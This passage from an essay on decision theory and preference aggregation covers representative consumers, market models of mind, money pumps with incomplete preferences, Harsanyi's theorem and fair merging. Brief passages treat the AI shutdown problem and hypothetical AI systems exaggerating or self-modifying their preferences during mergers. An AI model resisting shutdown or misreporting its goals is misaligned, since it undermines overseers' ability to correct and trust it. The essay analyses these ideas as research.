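These theorems prove that badly behaved economies are possible, not that they are common. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, notes that data on total demand over time rarely contradict the hypothesis of a single consumer. Large differences between people may even make total demand better behaved. Kirman describes a result of Werner Hildenbrand's, that demand for each good falls as its price rises if each higher income class contains a smaller share of the population. Jean-Michel Grandmont gave an example in which preferences are so spread out that total demand is well behaved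 even if individuals maximise nothing and only keep within their budgets. A group can thus look coherent because its members' oddities cancel out, so a group's coherence is only weak evidence that its members are coherent.

### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Macroeconomists often model all the consumers in a country as one person. Kirman thought this practice deserved "a decent burial", and the first of his reasons was the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem.

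He also argued that a representative who fits the economy today may not fit it after a policy change. His example, from Kupiec and Sharpe, is a rule that limits how much investors may borrow to buy shares. The rule affects only some investors, so it changes the hidden state. The economy then needs a different representative, and predictions based on the old one will be wrong.

Kirman also objects that tests of a model with one consumer are hard to interpret. If data contradict the model, the theory of how consumers behave may be wrong, or the economy may not behave like one consumer. For instance, spending in the United States varies less than a standard theory of saving predicts for a single person. Richard Clarida obtained much the same smoothness by modeling people who all follow the theory but differ in age.

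Kirman's most surprising objection is that a representative can predict every purchase correctly and still disagree with every consumer about which situation is better. In 1984 Michael Jerison constructed an example in which the representative prefers situation A to situation B while every consumer prefers B to A. A payment of less than half a per cent of total income would have removed that disagreement, but in 1997 Jerison built an example with a much larger one. Two consumers have equal incomes, and the price of one good doubles. Both need 75 per cent more income to be as well off as before, but their representative needs only 12 per cent more. If the government raised everyone's income by 30 per cent, the representative would prefer the new situation to the original one, although both consumers would be worse off.

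The discrepancy comes from what people buy while the price is rising. The representative's compensation is calculated by raising the price in small steps and adding up the extra cost, at each step, of the amount people are then buying. Jerison chose preferences under which a consumer who falls slightly below the original standard of living buys hardly any of the good. The consumers need compensation at different rates at first, so an average payment leaves one of them short. That consumer cuts back, which lowers the next payment, and soon both are short. They then buy so little that further price rises seem to cost almost nothing.

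This example requires unusual preferences, since both consumers buy more of the other good as they become poorer. The disagreement is much smaller in the models economists normally use. If the representative has proportional preferences and spends a fixed share of its budget on each good, doubling one price produces a discrepancy of at most about 6 per cent. In Jerison's examples based on models of economic growth, the discrepancy was below 3.4 per cent. But Jerison also shows that every smooth utility function is the representative's function in some group whose members all disagree with the representative about something, so one cannot detect the disagreement by studying the function alone.

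Even with ordinary preferences, it may be impossible to tell from total purchases whether a change helps the members. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev consider a population that always spends 1 dollar on one good and 2 on another, say apples and bread. Apples rise from 1 dollar to 32, and bread falls from 64 to 32. If everyone has the same tastes and spends a third of their money on apples, the change is as bad for them as losing half their income, a total loss of 1.50 dollars. But the same purchases could come from one person with 2 dollars who eats only bread and another with 1 dollar who eats only apples. The bread eater can now buy twice as much, which is worth 2 dollars to her at the old prices, while the apple eater loses the equivalent of 97 cents. Together they gain about a dollar. Both populations buy the same totals at every set of prices, so they have the same representative.

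A composite can therefore act as one agent without acting on its members' behalf. The representative's utility function summarizes what the group buys, and economists who use it to judge policies also assume that it reflects the members' welfare. That assumption is sound if someone always divides income in the way that is best according to a social welfare function, which ranks outcomes based on every member's utility. The representative's preferences are then those of the person who divides the income. Paul Samuelson described families this way in 1956. But a group can have a representative without having such a person. Jerison's *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (2023) shows that a representative can exist even when no social welfare function ranks the group's division of income as best.

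### A mind run as a market

The computer scientist Eric Baum modeled a mind as a market. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes the Hayek Machine, a learning program made of many simple agents that trade with each other. He tested it on Blocks World, a simulated table of blocks much like the one where Minsky's Builder makes towers. Baum's agents bid for the right to make the next move, rather than calling on one another for help as Minsky's do. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, moves some blocks, then receives the next winner's bid or any reward for finishing the task.

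Suppose a finished stack of blocks earns 10 dollars. An agent that can place the last block makes a profit if it bids 9. The agent that prepared the position for it receives the 9, so it can afford to bid 8, and so on back to the first move. Agents that pay more than they earn go broke and disappear. Agents that make useful early moves therefore earn money from a success that comes much later, without a central program working out which moves contributed to it.

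Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* lists three effects of such prices. The price of an agent's turn comes to estimate the future reward from using that agent, the agent with the highest estimate acts next, and a new agent can enter only if it has a higher expected utility than its direct competitors. Baum's program had to discover that its goal was to copy a stack of blocks. This involved problems like the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires repeatedly moving pieces out of the way and back.

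Baum reports that the 1999 version learned to solve harder Blocks World problems than any earlier learning program. It could solve arbitrary problems efficiently, but only when it was rewarded for partial progress and given a few simple features for describing the table. The result is impressive for such simple agents, though Blocks World is small and artificial.

Like the market for apples and bread, the Hayek Machine has a hidden state. Two copies that face the same blocks may make different moves because different agents have survived in each. This dependence on history is intended, since the surviving agents and their bids are what the program has learned. The two markets differ more in what their members want. Traders A and B want different goods, so moving money between them changes what the market pursues, whereas Baum's agents all want money, which ultimately all comes from the reward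 for solving the task. The Hayek Machine is therefore a better model of how a mind might divide up a task than of how it might settle a conflict between finishing work and going to bed.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000) developed the approach further by evolving an economy of program modules. They argued that ordinary evolutionary methods stall on most complex problems because they search for a whole program at once. An economy that pays each module for its own contribution can find good modules separately, which speeds up the search and can produce a compact solution. John Holland's classifier systems of 1986 had already used an economic model to assign credit to modules, but according to Baum and Durdanovic, these systems never achieved their goal.

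## Whether members would contract their way to a single utility function

Requiring every member's consent protects veto committees and markets from losses but also makes them miss gains. In 2023 Wentworth argued that members who noticed the missed gains would make binding deals until the group had a utility function.

### A dollar lost and a dollar missed

Agents with incomplete preferences can also face a money pump. Suppose a woman can't say whether she would rather have a Fabergé egg or her wedding album, and adding a dollar to either one would not settle it. She has the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers her the album for both, and since she has no preference, she may accept. The dealer then offers her the egg, without the dollar, for the album. If she accepts again, she is a dollar poorer than if she had never traded. In the usual notation, she prefers A (the egg and a dollar) to A−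 (the egg alone), cannot compare B (the album) with either, and has traded A for B and then B for A−.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley discusses this pump, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. He points out that the agent's preferences never require it to accept the trades. The woman could have refused either offer without acting against any preference, unlike the firm, which preferred every move it made around its cycle of offices. If she flips a coin at each offer, she has a one in four chance of losing the dollar.

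A veto committee never loses it. If one member cares more about the egg and the other about the album, the first offer fails and the committee keeps A. But suppose the committee starts with the egg alone, and the dealer first offers the album for the egg, then the egg and a dollar for the album. The member who prefers the egg blocks the first trade, so the second can't happen, and the committee misses a dollar it could have had along with the egg.

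Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) has terms for this difference. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it neither accepts sure losses nor forgoes sure gains. The veto committee is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

### John and David's contract

Wentworth wrote *Why Not Subagents?* with David Lorell and credits its main idea to Nate Soares, who gives his own account of their conversation in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth returned to the idea when Thornley proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the assumptions behind the problem Thornley was addressing.

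In the post's example, its authors, John Wentworth and David Lorell, have to share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree about anchovy, which David ranks above pepperoni and John ranks below mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either one. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern *strong incompleteness*. No utility function fits it, because anchovy would need the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, even though pepperoni must have a higher utility than mushroom.

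Suppose they start with cheese and receive three offers. Each offer is to swap their current pizza for one of the five, chosen at random, and either of them can veto the swap. There are 125 equally likely sequences of offers, and counting them gives the chances in the fourth column.

| Final pizza | John's utility | David's utility | Chance with vetoes | Chance with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
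| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 0.104 | 0.056 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 0.232 | 0.280 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 0.488 | 0.488 |

When John and David can each veto a change of topping, the topping they get first affects which changes are blocked. If they start with anchovy, David blocks a switch to pepperoni, and if they start with mushroom, John blocks a switch to anchovy.

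Before the first offer, John and David could sign a contract. John promises never to veto a move from mushroom to anchovy. In return, David promises never to veto a move from anchovy to pepperoni, but his promise takes effect only with probability 7/9. A single random draw, made as soon as they sign, decides whether it does. John's promise alone would raise the chance of anchovy from 0.168 to 0.224. If both promises always took effect, that chance would fall to 0.152. With David's probability set at 7/9, it stays at 0.168, and the contract only moves a probability of 0.048 from mushroom to pepperoni. Each member's expected utility rises from 3.024 to 3.072.

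With these utilities, both would gain even if David's promise always took effect. John would expect 3.104 and David 3.056. But David's gain depends on how much he likes anchovy. If he valued it at 6 and sausage at 7, he would lose from this simpler deal because he would give up too much anchovy. With the random draw, he gains however much he likes anchovy, because the only net effect is to replace some mushroom with pepperoni.

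### From one contract to a utility function

*Why Not Subagents?* repeats this step in its general argument. Whenever a group prefers B to A and cannot compare C with either, its members can agree to trade A for C with some probability and C for B with some probability, choosing the probabilities so that C turns up as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes get B instead of A, which every member prefers.

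The post then shows that a group without strong incompleteness has a utility function. Suppose the group prefers B to A and has no preference between B and C. It must have a preference between A and C, because otherwise the three options would form the forbidden pattern. It cannot prefer A to C, since by transitivity it would then prefer B to C. So it prefers C to A, just as it prefers B to A. A utility function can therefore assign the same number to options between which the group has no preference, and higher numbers to options it prefers.

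John and David's contract leads to a single utility function whatever the result of the draw. If David's promise takes effect, the pair ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If it does not, pepperoni and anchovy tie for second.

The last premise concerns stability. A group with strongly incomplete preferences has a reason to change, because some further contract would benefit every member. Only a group with a utility function has no such reason. Wentworth and Lorell admit that bargaining may break down, and that the argument does not determine which utility function the members will settle on.

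They also ask economists who doubt that real markets have a representative agent why, if they are right, they aren't rich, since anyone who arranged the missing contracts could take a share of the gains. One reader imagined an entrepreneur offering a deal to neighbours who veto each other's building projects, in which each would give up certain vetoes with carefully chosen probabilities.

Even if every step works, the result is weaker than it sounds. The tie for second place in the ranking hides a disagreement, since John would still veto a move from pepperoni to anchovy if someone added a dollar. Once "anchovy with a dollar" is on the menu, strong incompleteness returns and the pair needs another contract. Wentworth and Lorell treat the refusal to switch between tied options as something any small incentive would overcome, but in a real deadlock the incentive may have to be large. The utility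 function also ranks pizzas, not lotteries. As a reader pointed out, an expected utility maximiser must satisfy the independence axiom too, which the argument doesn't establish.

### When the members would sign

The contract works only if John and David sign it early enough. Suppose they already have a mushroom pizza. With vetoes, they would accept pepperoni whenever someone offered it, so trading for anchovy first would not make pepperoni more likely. John's promise would only turn some final mushroom pizzas into anchovy ones. If both promises took effect, his expected utility over three offers would fall from 3.272 to 3.12. David has nothing to give him in return, because they would never have anchovy without John's promise.

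The general method fails here for the same reason. The chance of anchovy under the vetoes is zero, and it stays at zero only if John promises nothing. The contract argument applies best to members who do not yet know whose favourite will turn up first. This is a serious restriction, because real committees seldom negotiate before they have anything to lose.

It also requires that members can't back out. If the draw releases David from his promise, which happens with probability 2/9, John's expected utility is 2.96. He would have had 3.024 with no contract, so he would want to withdraw.

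The need for enforcement is even clearer in the committee whose members each value their preferred topping at 5 dollars. Suppose it is equally likely to start with mushroom or pepperoni, and will then get an offer of the other pizza plus a dollar for each member. If both keep their vetoes, each member expects 2.50 dollars' worth of benefit. If both give them up, each expects 3.50. But a member who gives up the veto alone expects only 50 cents, while the other expects 5.50. Each does better by keeping the veto whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm can enforce the better arrangement through its statutes. The parts of a mind have no court to go to, and would need some form of trust. (Some writers jokingly call the process of building it "crystal healing".)

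Members must also agree on terms. John and David both gain if David's promise takes effect with any probability above 4/9. John wants that probability to be 1, and David wants it as low as John will accept. If John's tastes are private, he can exaggerate how much he hates anchovy and hold out for better terms. A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* cited the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem: when a buyer and a seller each have private information about what a good is worth to them, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every beneficial trade without an outside subsidy. The version with 7/9 avoids some of this difficulty because John and David can both accept it without revealing how strong their preferences are, but nothing compels them to settle on it.

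The same reader noted that contracts can be expensive to make. John and David's contract gives each of them the benefit of pepperoni over mushroom about one time in twenty. If each would pay 2 dollars for that improvement, the contract is worth less than 10 cents to each, which is less than an evening's negotiation would cost. Large groups that face the same trade thousands of times have much more to gain.

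Wentworth and Lorell themselves have doubts about the argument, because it assumes that members think ahead when they sign the contract but, while trading, consider only whether the pizza on offer is better than the one they have. They suggest that this is realistic when something else, such as a designer or evolution, sets the preferences in advance. Thornley replied that the argument then concerns how valuable commitments are to a far-sighted designer, not whether an agent is under pressure to complete its own preferences.

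He added that a commitment may not help. Suppose a short-sighted agent will face one of two situations, each with probability 1/2. In the first, choosing B would later lead to A+, an improved version of A. In the second, choosing A would later lead to B+. The agent misses an improvement if it chooses A in the first situation or B in the second. A designer who cannot tell which situation will arise gains nothing by fixing the choice in advance, because either choice misses an improvement half the time. If the first situation has probability 0.6, committing the agent to B lowers the chance of a miss to 0.4, but only foresight can lower it further.

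If the members think ahead while trading, a pizza's value to them includes what they might trade it for later. When many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, even members who dislike mushroom should want a mushroom pizza. The value of that pizza falls as the evening goes on and changes with any news about the vegetarians. So a sensible contract would specify a policy for responding to time and information rather than a fixed ranking of pizzas. As one reader observed, a group with such a policy would not try to protect its current ranking from change. Only the preferences the members shared from the start would stay fixed.

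The members may also disagree about which offers are likely, so there may be no single probability that both consider fair, although they could then bet with each other. Some moves are also irreversible. If John's concession leads to a state that nobody can leave, David cannot return the favour. The reply in the discussion was that the probability of the missing trade is then zero, and the group is indifferent between completing its preferences and leaving them as they are. This considerably weakens the original claim that the group has an incentive to complete them.

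### Sticking to a plan

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a different solution. An agent with incomplete preferences can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The woman who gave up the egg and a dollar for the album would then refuse the egg alone. She would avoid the money pump and still have no preference between the egg and the album.

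Thornley argues that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B, which is worse than A. This goes against the agent's preferences only if it prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A. Every outcome of turning down A would then be worse than A, and the agent would have foreseen this and kept A.

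In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson tries to show that an agent that violates any axiom of expected utility theory can be money-pumped, even if it can foresee every offer. According to Thornley, the book's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so he denies that any theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing something worse by its own preferences. A critic answered with a short proof that an agent with cyclic preferences can be money-pumped. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that ruling out cycles is not nearly enough to establish a utility function.

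His policy would not give John and David the gain from their contract. They already follow it under the vetoes, since they never end up with a pizza worse than one they turned down. This is because the only pizza they turn down for mushroom, apart from cheese, is anchovy, and they cannot compare anchovy with mushroom. They still finish with mushroom too often, and to do better they would have to look ahead and compare whole plans.

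In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposed the Caprice Rule, which does look ahead. Under this rule, an agent that has A and knows it can exchange A for B and then B for A+ will make at least the first exchange. Petersen developed the idea formally as Dynamic Strong Maximality, which extends a choice rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). At each step the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable, and avoids any that would leave it with something worse than an option it has passed up. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* derives conditions under which such an agent never follows a course that it can foresee will leave it worse off.

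Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades will be available. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they don't know whether anyone will offer pepperoni later. Thornley answered that they can treat the uncertain future as a lottery. If a later offer of A+ has probability 1/2, and the agent would accept it with probability p, then choosing B now amounts to a lottery that yields A+ with probability p/2 and B otherwise. If the agent prefers this lottery to A, it takes the lottery. If it has no preference between them, keeping A is not a mistake.

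Another participant argued that an agent that keeps A does worse than one that chooses B and hopes for A+, because the second agent ends with either an improvement on A or something it can't compare with A. Thornley showed that this standard leads to a cycle. By the same reasoning, B beats a coin toss between A+ and B−, which beats A. A in turn beats a coin toss between A− and B+, which beats B. If the agent preferred each of these options to the next, it would be exposed to the kind of money pump that everyone agrees is harmful.

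### Whether the plan captures the gain

John and David's contract is harder to refuse than the one in Thornley's example, because it keeps the chance of anchovy constant. Both members gain from it on average, but it doesn't leave both better off in any of the 125 sequences. Whenever it changes the final pizza, it either replaces something else with anchovy or replaces anchovy with something else, which always suits one member and not the other.

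Each member of a committee of expected utility maximisers cares about averages, so this makes no difference to them and they would sign the contract. A single agent with incomplete preferences might not reason this way. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin lands, the woman has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. But the left box gives her an extra dollar and the same chances of getting the egg or the album as the right box.

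In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must prefer the left box, against the view that she may choose the right one because it is certain not to turn out worse. According to *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, any plausible theory for agents with incomplete preferences violates transitivity if, like that view, it never requires them to disprefer an option that never does worse than another. The two boxes show why, since they were equally good gambles before the added dollar made the left one better.

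If Francis and Gustafsson are right, an agent that ranks whole plans will prefer the contract to the vetoes, and it can adopt the contract's terms as its own plan without signing anything. So looking ahead captures the gain, as long as the agent knows the probabilities. But once the agent adopts the plan, it makes the same exchanges that John and David would make under their contract, which raises the question of whether it differs from a utility maximiser at all.

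A participant in the discussion doubted that behaviour could show that an agent lacks a utility function, because one can always find a utility function that would have produced the same series of actions. Thornley disagreed and gave an example in which the agent exchanges A for B, exchanges B back for A, and then refuses to exchange A for B+. The participant answered that a maximiser who likes A best could make the same choices as a roundabout way of ending up with A. The participant was considering a single series of choices, which rarely rules out a utility function, while Thornley was asking how the agent would behave across many separate decisions. It might choose at random between A and B, and between A+ and B, but reliably choose A+ over A, which no utility function would produce.

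Thornley's test is better for predicting the agent. The agent has no preference between a plan that ranks pepperoni above anchovy and one that ranks anchovy above pepperoni, so it may follow the first tonight and the second tomorrow, when it gets a new pizza and three new offers. An observer who inferred a utility function from tonight's choices would then be wrong about tomorrow's. Such reversals are less frequent when each plan covers a longer series of decisions.

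A critic of Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* made a similar complaint about trammelling, in which an agent's past choices gradually narrow its options until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. He thought Petersen had merely moved all the trammelling to the moment when the agent picks its plan. Petersen replied that the agent still has a substantial choice. If an agent compares pizzas only when they have the same topping, and then prefers the larger one, Petersen's rule eliminates all but the largest pizza with each topping but leaves the choice of topping open.

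Wentworth noticed a weakness in Thornley's examples: the agent is always indifferent between keeping its incomplete preferences and completing them. Thornley conceded the point. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to resist losing that preference, since without it the agent would later choose y, but an agent with no preference between x and y has no reason to resist acquiring one, because the new preference would only lead to choices it does not mind. Incomplete preferences may therefore survive money pumps and still disappear through accident or outside influence.

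In a reply to Thornley, Gustafsson objected to the policy itself, arguing that when the woman has to choose between the album and the egg alone, she has no reason to rule out the egg. She could once have kept the egg and a dollar, but that option is gone, and neither of the remaining ones is better than the other. His argument relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, by which a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Thornley restated his position in 2025 to address this objection, arguing that someone who designs an artificial agent need not care whether philosophers would call it rational to make a plan and stick to it. If the agent can do so, money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences.

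This answer works better for a single agent than for a committee. The plan was to exchange the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg and a dollar. The woman can carry it out without inner resistance, because at the second step she has no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. In the committee, the album's supporter would much rather keep the album at that point and can veto the exchange. The egg's supporter can foresee this and will not give up the egg. The committee can follow the plan only if something prevents the album's supporter from using the veto, so sticking to a plan requires the same kind of enforceable agreement that Wentworth and Lorell proposed.

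## Merging by a weighted sum of utilities, and the objection from fairness

Members who can make binding agreements could go beyond giving up some vetoes and merge, which means designing a new agent together and letting it make all their decisions. John and David's contract ranked pizzas but not lotteries, so it left open whether the pair would satisfy the independence axiom. If the members want the merged agent to satisfy all the axioms, and so to maximise expected utility, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi considerably narrows down its utility function.

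### Harsanyi's theorem

By the 1950s many economists thought it naive to add up people's utilities, since nobody knew how to measure or compare them. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the sum from assumptions that don't mention addition:

- Each member maximises expected utility.
- The composite also maximises expected utility, and everyone uses the same probabilities.
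- Whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the composite is too.

It follows that there are fixed weights w_1, …, w_n such that, for every outcome x,

U(x) = w_1 u_1(x) + w_2 u_2(x) + … + w_n u_n(x) + a constant,

where U is the composite's utility function and u_1, …, u_n are the members'.

A small case shows why. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about whether they get a cake. A coin toss between "a cake each" and "no cake" gives each of them a chance of one half. So does a coin toss between "a cake for Alice" and "a cake for Bob". Neither minds which toss takes place, so the composite must be indifferent as well. Since it values a toss at the average of the two outcomes,

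U(a cake each) + U(no cake) = U(a cake for Alice) + U(a cake for Bob).

If no cake has utility 0, a cake each is worth exactly the sum of what the two single cakes are worth.

The general proof uses the same idea. Any lottery gives each member some expected utility. If two lotteries produce the same list of expected utilities, every member is indifferent between them, so the composite's expected utility can depend only on the list. Mixing two lotteries mixes both their lists and the composite's expected utilities in the same proportion. The only functions of a list that behave this way are weighted sums plus a constant.

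The three assumptions so far allow negative weights. For example, an agent whose sole aim is to keep cake away from Alice satisfies all three. The weights are all positive if we require the composite to prefer lottery p to lottery q whenever no member finds p worse and at least one finds it better. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi suggested this stronger condition in a footnote, and Greaves states the theorem with it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

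The theorem depends on the shared probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that it does not extend to situations where members may disagree about how likely something is.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An agent that counts Alice's cake a hundred times as heavily as Bob's still satisfies every condition. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to a hypothetical AI that acts for all of humanity, and the theorem doesn't determine the weights there either.

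It isn't clear what equal weights would be, since the unit of each member's utility scale is arbitrary. One convention gives each member's worst option utility 0 and their best option utility 1. Under this convention, the weights depend on which options are on the list. If someone adds the option of burning down Bob's house, the difference between cake and no cake becomes tiny on Bob's scale, and the composite will almost ignore his wish for cake.

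Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to Harsanyi that, even with the weights fixed, the sum may not measure how well off the members are. If Alice is cautious when she chooses between lotteries, her second cake adds less to her utility than her first, though it might do her just as much good. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so there was no other quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. The dispute doesn't affect how a merged agent behaves, but it matters for judging whether the merger was good for its members.

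### One cake for two

In 2025 the researcher Richard Ngo argued that a weighted sum is a poor way to merge. In his example, Alice and Bob are dividing one cake, and each values cake linearly, so twice as much is twice as good. If Alice's weight is larger, moving any crumb from Bob to Alice raises the sum, so the merged agent gives her the whole cake. If Bob's weight is larger, he gets it all. If the weights are equal, every division gives the same sum, so the agent is indifferent between them.

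Ngo found all three results unsatisfactory. The indifferent agent could divide the cake equally, but if someone offered it 1.01 cakes on condition that Alice got everything, it would accept. Bob would lose his half so that the total could grow by a hundredth of a cake. More fundamentally, Ngo objects that nothing protects Alice's and Bob's separate interests after the merger.

A reader replied that Ngo had not taken the linear utilities seriously. Alice finds an even chance of a whole cake just as good as half a cake, and an even chance of slightly more than a whole cake better. She should therefore welcome an agent that serves whoever it can serve with less waste. Suppose the agent bakes one cake a week. Each week either Alice or Bob, equally often, lives so far away that a fifth of any cake sent there spoils. If the agent always divides the cake equally, each gets 0.5 of a cake in weeks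 when they live nearer and 0.4 when they live farther away, or 0.45 on average. If it maximizes the sum of their utilities with equal weights, it sends the whole cake to whoever lives nearer, and each gets 0.5 on average.

This works because Alice and Bob take turns being easier to serve. If Bob always lived far away, he would get nothing under equal weights, so he would insist on a larger weight before merging. If his weight were 1.25 and Alice's were 1, the agent would again be indifferent between all divisions.

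The example also depends heavily on utility being linear in cake. Most people care less about the second half of a cake than about the first. If each member's utility is the square root of their share, an agent that weights them equally divides the cake equally, and one that weights Alice twice as heavily as Bob gives her 80 per cent.

### Mergers on the Pareto frontier

Another reader defended the weighted sum more generally. Alice and Bob should not settle for a merger if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other, so they should choose a pair of expected utilities on the Pareto frontier. They can also toss a biased coin to choose between two mergers, which makes every point on the straight line between two attainable pairs attainable too. The set of attainable pairs is therefore convex, and through any point on its frontier there is a straight line with the whole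 set on one side. The slope of that line corresponds to a pair of weights, and the chosen point maximises the sum with those weights.

With square-root utilities, the frontier is curved and each pair of weights picks a single point, so Alice and Bob can bargain over the weights and then build the agent. With linear utilities, the frontier is a straight line from all the cake for Alice to all the cake for Bob. An agent with equal weights is indifferent between all the points on this line, but Alice and Bob are not. The reader suggested that if they agree Alice should expect 0.6 of the cake, they toss a weighted coin as they merge. With probability 0.6 they become an agent that serves only Alice, and otherwise one that serves only Bob.

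(There is a technical wrinkle. If the straight stretch runs smoothly into curves at its ends, no weights single out an end point, and the members can only get as close to it as they like.)

A coin toss matters most when the members can't share. One participant in a related discussion imagined two AI systems: one wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. Splitting the universe equally would satisfy neither. An agent that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the system with the less likely goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss to decide which goal the new agent pursues. The odds need not be even, since a system that expects to win a war for the universe can demand better odds.

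The frontier argument is sound, but the weights may be worked out only after the choice is made. Alice and Bob could reach a point on the frontier by haggling, and a mathematician could then find weights for which that point is best. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't cover the coin toss. If the pair prefers the toss to either of its outcomes, the pair doesn't maximise expected utility, even though the agent the toss produces does.

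### False reports and broken deals

Ngo accepted much of this for idealised bargaining. His rejoinder was that it quickly falls apart when the members don't trust each other.

Building the sum requires knowing the members' utilities, and often the only way to learn them is to ask. In the square-root case with equal weights, Bob can raise his share from 50 to 80 per cent by claiming to care twice as much as he does. Putting both utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't prevent this. Bob can claim that he has no use for more than 80 per cent of the cake but values each equal portion up to that point equally. The sum is then highest when he gets exactly 80 per cent.

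A different weakness of the coin toss is that the loser no longer gains anything from the deal and has a strong incentive to break it. Ngo compared a merger to a marriage. One spouse could make every decision while giving full weight to the other's wishes, which would avoid the inefficiency of acting at cross purposes. But few people would trust a spouse with that much power, because the spouse could later stop caring about their wishes. Couples, like democratic countries, therefore accept some inefficiency to keep power divided.

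Another participant suggested that AI systems could avoid both problems by jointly supervising the construction of a successor, checking its program, handing over all their resources and shutting down, leaving nobody to break the deal. Ngo answered that they could combine their goals this way only if each one's program contained an explicit utility function. If the goals were encoded in a neural network that nobody could interpret, the systems would still have to rely on each other's reports of them. A system might even change itself beforehand to actually have the exaggerated preferences it wanted to claim.

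These are objections to reaching the merger, not to the theorem, and they apply much more to some coalitions than to others. Ngo noted that companies merge fairly easily because they have something close to an explicit goal, shareholder value. Companies can also use courts. The wishes inside a person have neither a goal of that kind nor courts. For such members, Ngo favours procedures that don't depend on honesty, such as letting Alice cut the cake and Bob choose a piece, and he builds a wider theory of agency on these procedures.

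### When a coin toss is better than either result

Even members who are honest and keep their promises may object to the weighted sum as unfair. Suppose the cake is indivisible and the composite finds it equally good whether Alice or Bob gets it. Independence then implies that replacing "Bob gets the cake" with "Alice gets the cake" in a fair coin toss between the two doesn't change the toss's value, so the toss is exactly as good as giving Alice the cake outright.

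In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's paper, Diamond found this unacceptable because the outright gift, unlike the toss, gives Bob no chance. He accepted the axiom for an individual's choices but thought a society may also care about how it reaches an outcome.

If Alice and Bob care only about cake, describing outcomes in more detail can save independence only if the composite cares about something that neither of them cares about. "Alice wins the cake in a fair toss" and "Alice is given the cake" would then be different outcomes, and an expected utility maximiser may value the first more highly. But Alice and Bob are both indifferent between these outcomes, so Harsanyi's third assumption requires the composite to be indifferent too.

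Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, chose to give up independence instead. His *The Geometric Expectation* (2022) defines an average that raises each value to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A composite that combines its members with this average, weighting them equally, ranks lotteries by the product of the members' expected utilities.

| | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Sum | Product |
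|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the cake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob gets the cake | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A fair coin decides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A coin with 90% odds for Alice decides | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 |

A composite that maximises the sum is indifferent between all four. One that maximises the product prefers the fair toss to either certain result. It still respects its members' preferences over lotteries, because the product depends only on their expected utilities and rises when either utility rises, as long as both are above zero. Garrabrant calls this approach geometric rationality.

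The product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which the parties maximise the product of their gains over having no deal. Nobody has to compare Alice's units with Bob's, since doubling all her utilities doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. This removes the main difficulty Harsanyi left open. But the result depends on what each party would get without a deal. If Alice could get 0.2 of a cake without Bob, while Bob could get nothing without her, the product of their gains is highest when Alice has a 60 per cent chance of the cake. Members who disagree about what would happen without a deal will therefore disagree about what is fair.

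For a single decision, the product and the weighted sum needn't conflict. Garrabrant showed that one can always rescale the members' utilities so that the choice with the highest product also has the highest sum and gives everyone the same expected utility. The two methods differ when the options change, because the scaling changes with them.

His example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob. Alice would rather live in Atlanta, and Bob in Boston. Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Suppose their utilities are as follows:

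| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

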